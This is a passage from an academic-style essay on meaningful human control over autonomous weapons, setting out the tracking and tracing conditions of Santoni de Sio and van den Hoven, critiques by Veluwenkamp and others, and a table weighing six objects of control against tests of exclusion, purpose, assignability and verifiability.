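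The ICRC also varies its requirements, but it would let states use a new kind of autonomous weapon within limits, unless the weapon targets people or is unpredictable by design. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require people to select the new weapon's targets until states agree otherwise. Their default is safer when nobody knows how a weapon will behave, but it requires international agreement on each exception. A state that relies on a missile-defence gun may refuse to join a treaty that makes the gun's legality depend on other governments.

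### The whole system as the object of control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose instead that people must control the whole system of people and machines that leads from a decision to its effects. This system includes designers, commanders and operators as well as software, weapons, training and rules. They build on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, and treat the weapon as part of the means by which people decide and act. On their account, a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

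**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts in its environment. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if their belief follows the truth. Suppose rain interrupts a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final between them instead. A viewer sees Federer win, believes he has won this year's final, and switches off. Federer then does win this year's final. The viewer's belief is true, but he does not know that Federer won, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

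A munition can succeed by accident in the same way. If it strikes an enemy radar but would also have struck a weather radar in the same place, it responded to the radar's pulses and not to the commander's reason for attacking.

**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in the design or use of the system

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have
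- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may justly blame them for those effects.

The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this with an airliner that automatically swerves to avoid a collision. The pilot should check before the flight that the system will let him do what he ought to do. He cannot inspect everything, so he relies on engineers and mechanics, and the designers have a duty to make such checks possible. If one of these people failed at their task, they may be responsible for an accident.

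### Tracking and tracing in the radar attack

The commander wants to destroy enemy radars while sparing civilians and crews who surrender. The munition on its own does not track these reasons, because it dives at any matching emitter.

The whole system may do better. If there were flats in the box, her staff would notice them on the map and she would move the box. The munition still cannot tell a block of flats from a barn, but the system responds to the presence of residents because the planners do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about self-driving cars, which engineers can keep under control by giving them lanes closed to cyclists. This approach works only for facts that someone learns in time to act on.

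Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the engineers know that weather radars match the target profile. They assume that commanders will check for weather radars, and they do not feel responsible for how others use the munition. The commander knows that she will answer for the strike, but thinks the seeker can distinguish weather radars from military ones. No single person both understands that the munition may attack a weather radar and accepts responsibility for the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard such a case as a responsibility gap.

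This is why they disagree with the scholar Mark Roorda, who argued that autonomous weapons remain under sufficient control if commanders follow NATO's targeting procedures. A procedure can make the commander formally responsible without giving her the necessary understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on how much a general would have to assess before deploying an autonomous weapon. His list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, how likely the enemy is to tamper with its software, and whether staff could deactivate it at once.

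A system can meet both conditions and still be used wrongly. If the commander knows that her munition cannot avoid harming civilians and launches it anyway to gain an advantage, the munition tracks her reasons and she understands what she is doing, so the strike is under meaningful human control even though it is a crime. This account therefore does more to establish who is accountable than to ensure compliance with the law.

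### Whose reasons, and how closely?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that their conditions leave open whose reasons the system must track. They might be the commander's, the designer's or the legislature's. If the commander wants to strike a radar near a hospital and her government's rules forbid it, the munition cannot track both her reasons and the government's. Someone has to decide whose reasons count before anyone can tell whether the system is under control.

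Veluwenkamp finds another ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason leads a person to act, such as the commander's belief that an emitter is an enemy radar. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against the act, such as the fact that the emitter belongs to a weather station. A munition that tracked her motivating reasons would strike the weather station, while one that tracked the normative reasons would not. Veluwenkamp argues that the account needs normative reasons because theories of responsibility need them. An addict, for example, acts on his motivating reasons but lacks control because he cannot respond to the good reasons he has to stop.

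This is a problem for anyone who expects tracking to identify the responsible person. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. The engineer, the commander and the minister then all have the same reason to spare the people in the flats, so finding that a system tracks that reason does not show which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers to solve this by letting tracing alone determine who is responsible.

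That seems right, but it makes tracking less of a test of *human* control. A weapon that always responded to the morally relevant facts, regardless of what any person wanted, would do very well on that test. Only tracing would then require a particular person to be involved.

It is also unclear how anyone would measure tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for "sufficient" responsiveness and accept that people must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to make the condition usable for designers of cars that a person or a computer can drive. As Veluwenkamp describes it, they arrange reasons on a scale by how close they are to the action. A driver's intention to steer right is close, while her plan to get home and her wish to do well at work are further away. In the radar attack, the scale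 would run from hitting this emitter, through opening a corridor for aircraft, to ending the war. The munition may serve the closest aim but hinder the others.

A simple success rate would not solve the problem, because it depends on where testers run the trials. Suppose the munition always does what the commander has reason to want over open desert and never does beside blocks of flats. It scores 95% if testers run 95 trials in the desert and five beside flats, but 50% if they run 50 of each. The score is informative only if the trials resemble the missions on which armed forces will use the munition.

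### Four tests for each object

A requirement of human control is useful if it passes four tests. It must exclude some weapon or use that a government might otherwise choose. Kakko notes that no state has publicly endorsed weapons completely outside human control, so a rule that excluded only those would change very little. The requirement should also serve one of the three reasons for wanting control. An identifiable person must be able to carry it out, and others must be able to check whether they did.

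| Object | Can it fail? | Which reason does it serve? | Can someone be assigned to it? | Can others verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon system | Yes, if it requires a working means of intervention | Compliance, in part | Yes, operators and designers | Mostly, by testing |
| Selection of targets | Yes for individual targets, no for kinds | Dignity; compliance, in part | Yes, whoever selects or approves | Partly, from records |
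| Attack and its effects | Yes, if the limits have to be tight enough to foresee the effects | Compliance and accountability | Yes, the person who decides on the attack | Partly, from mission limits and results |
| Use of force | Only with conditions for each strike | Accountability and compliance | Only if the rule names a person | With difficulty |
| Conduct of war | Yes, if it means restraining one's own forces | None of the three directly | Yes, political leaders | Hardly at all |
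| Whole system of people and machines | Yes, but the threshold is unclear | Accountability; compliance, in part | Yes for tracing, no for tracking | Partly for tracing, not yet for tracking |

Control over the **weapon system** best serves verification, because inspectors can test an abort link on a range. It only partly serves compliance, because working controls did not stop the Patriot crew from shooting down the Tornado.

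A rule about the **selection of targets** excludes weapons only if it requires a person to choose each individual target, since somebody always chooses the kind of target. That requirement would exclude the radar munition and the Brimstone's searching mode, and it is the only one that directly answers the argument from dignity. It is harder to verify than control over the device. The Brimstone has both modes in the same missile, so an inspector examining it could not tell which one a crew would use. Armed forces could record who chose each target and how long they took, but the records would not prove how much of that time they spent thinking about the choice.

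Control over an **attack and its effects** serves two reasons, because the person who decides on the attack can estimate the harm, set the limits, and answer for both. The requirement excludes the two-hour flight over an inhabited valley, as long as states cannot interpret it to allow oversized attacks or search areas. Investigators can compare a mission's limits with what the weapon hit, but they will find it harder to judge whether the commander's estimate was reasonable, because it relies on intelligence that her government will want to keep secret.

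A requirement of control over the **use of force** can be breached only if it demands, for each strike, a named person who has the information and can stop the strike in time. That person is well placed to answer for the strike and to prevent unlawful harm. Compliance is hard to verify because an outsider would need the internal messages that show who knew what, and when. Amoroso and Tamburrini want any treaty to include transparency obligations and verification procedures, though they leave most of the details open.

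None of the three reasons leads directly to control over the **conduct of war**, because a war can escalate even when every strike satisfies all three. The reason for wanting this control is to preserve peace and stability. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat that reason as less relevant to defining meaningful human control, but they expect their rules to help, because attacks that need human decisions cannot happen faster than people can decide. Political leaders clearly have the duty to exercise this control. Other states can hardly verify such control in advance, since they would have to inspect the command systems and software that a government guards most closely.

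For the **whole system**, tracing is easier to apply than tracking. Tracing requires at least one person to have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, so a ministry can meet it by training a particular commander. An examiner could ask her which civilian emitters the munition might mistake for an enemy radar, and whom people would blame if it struck one. To test for tracking, the examiner would first have to decide whose reasons count and how often the system must respond to them.
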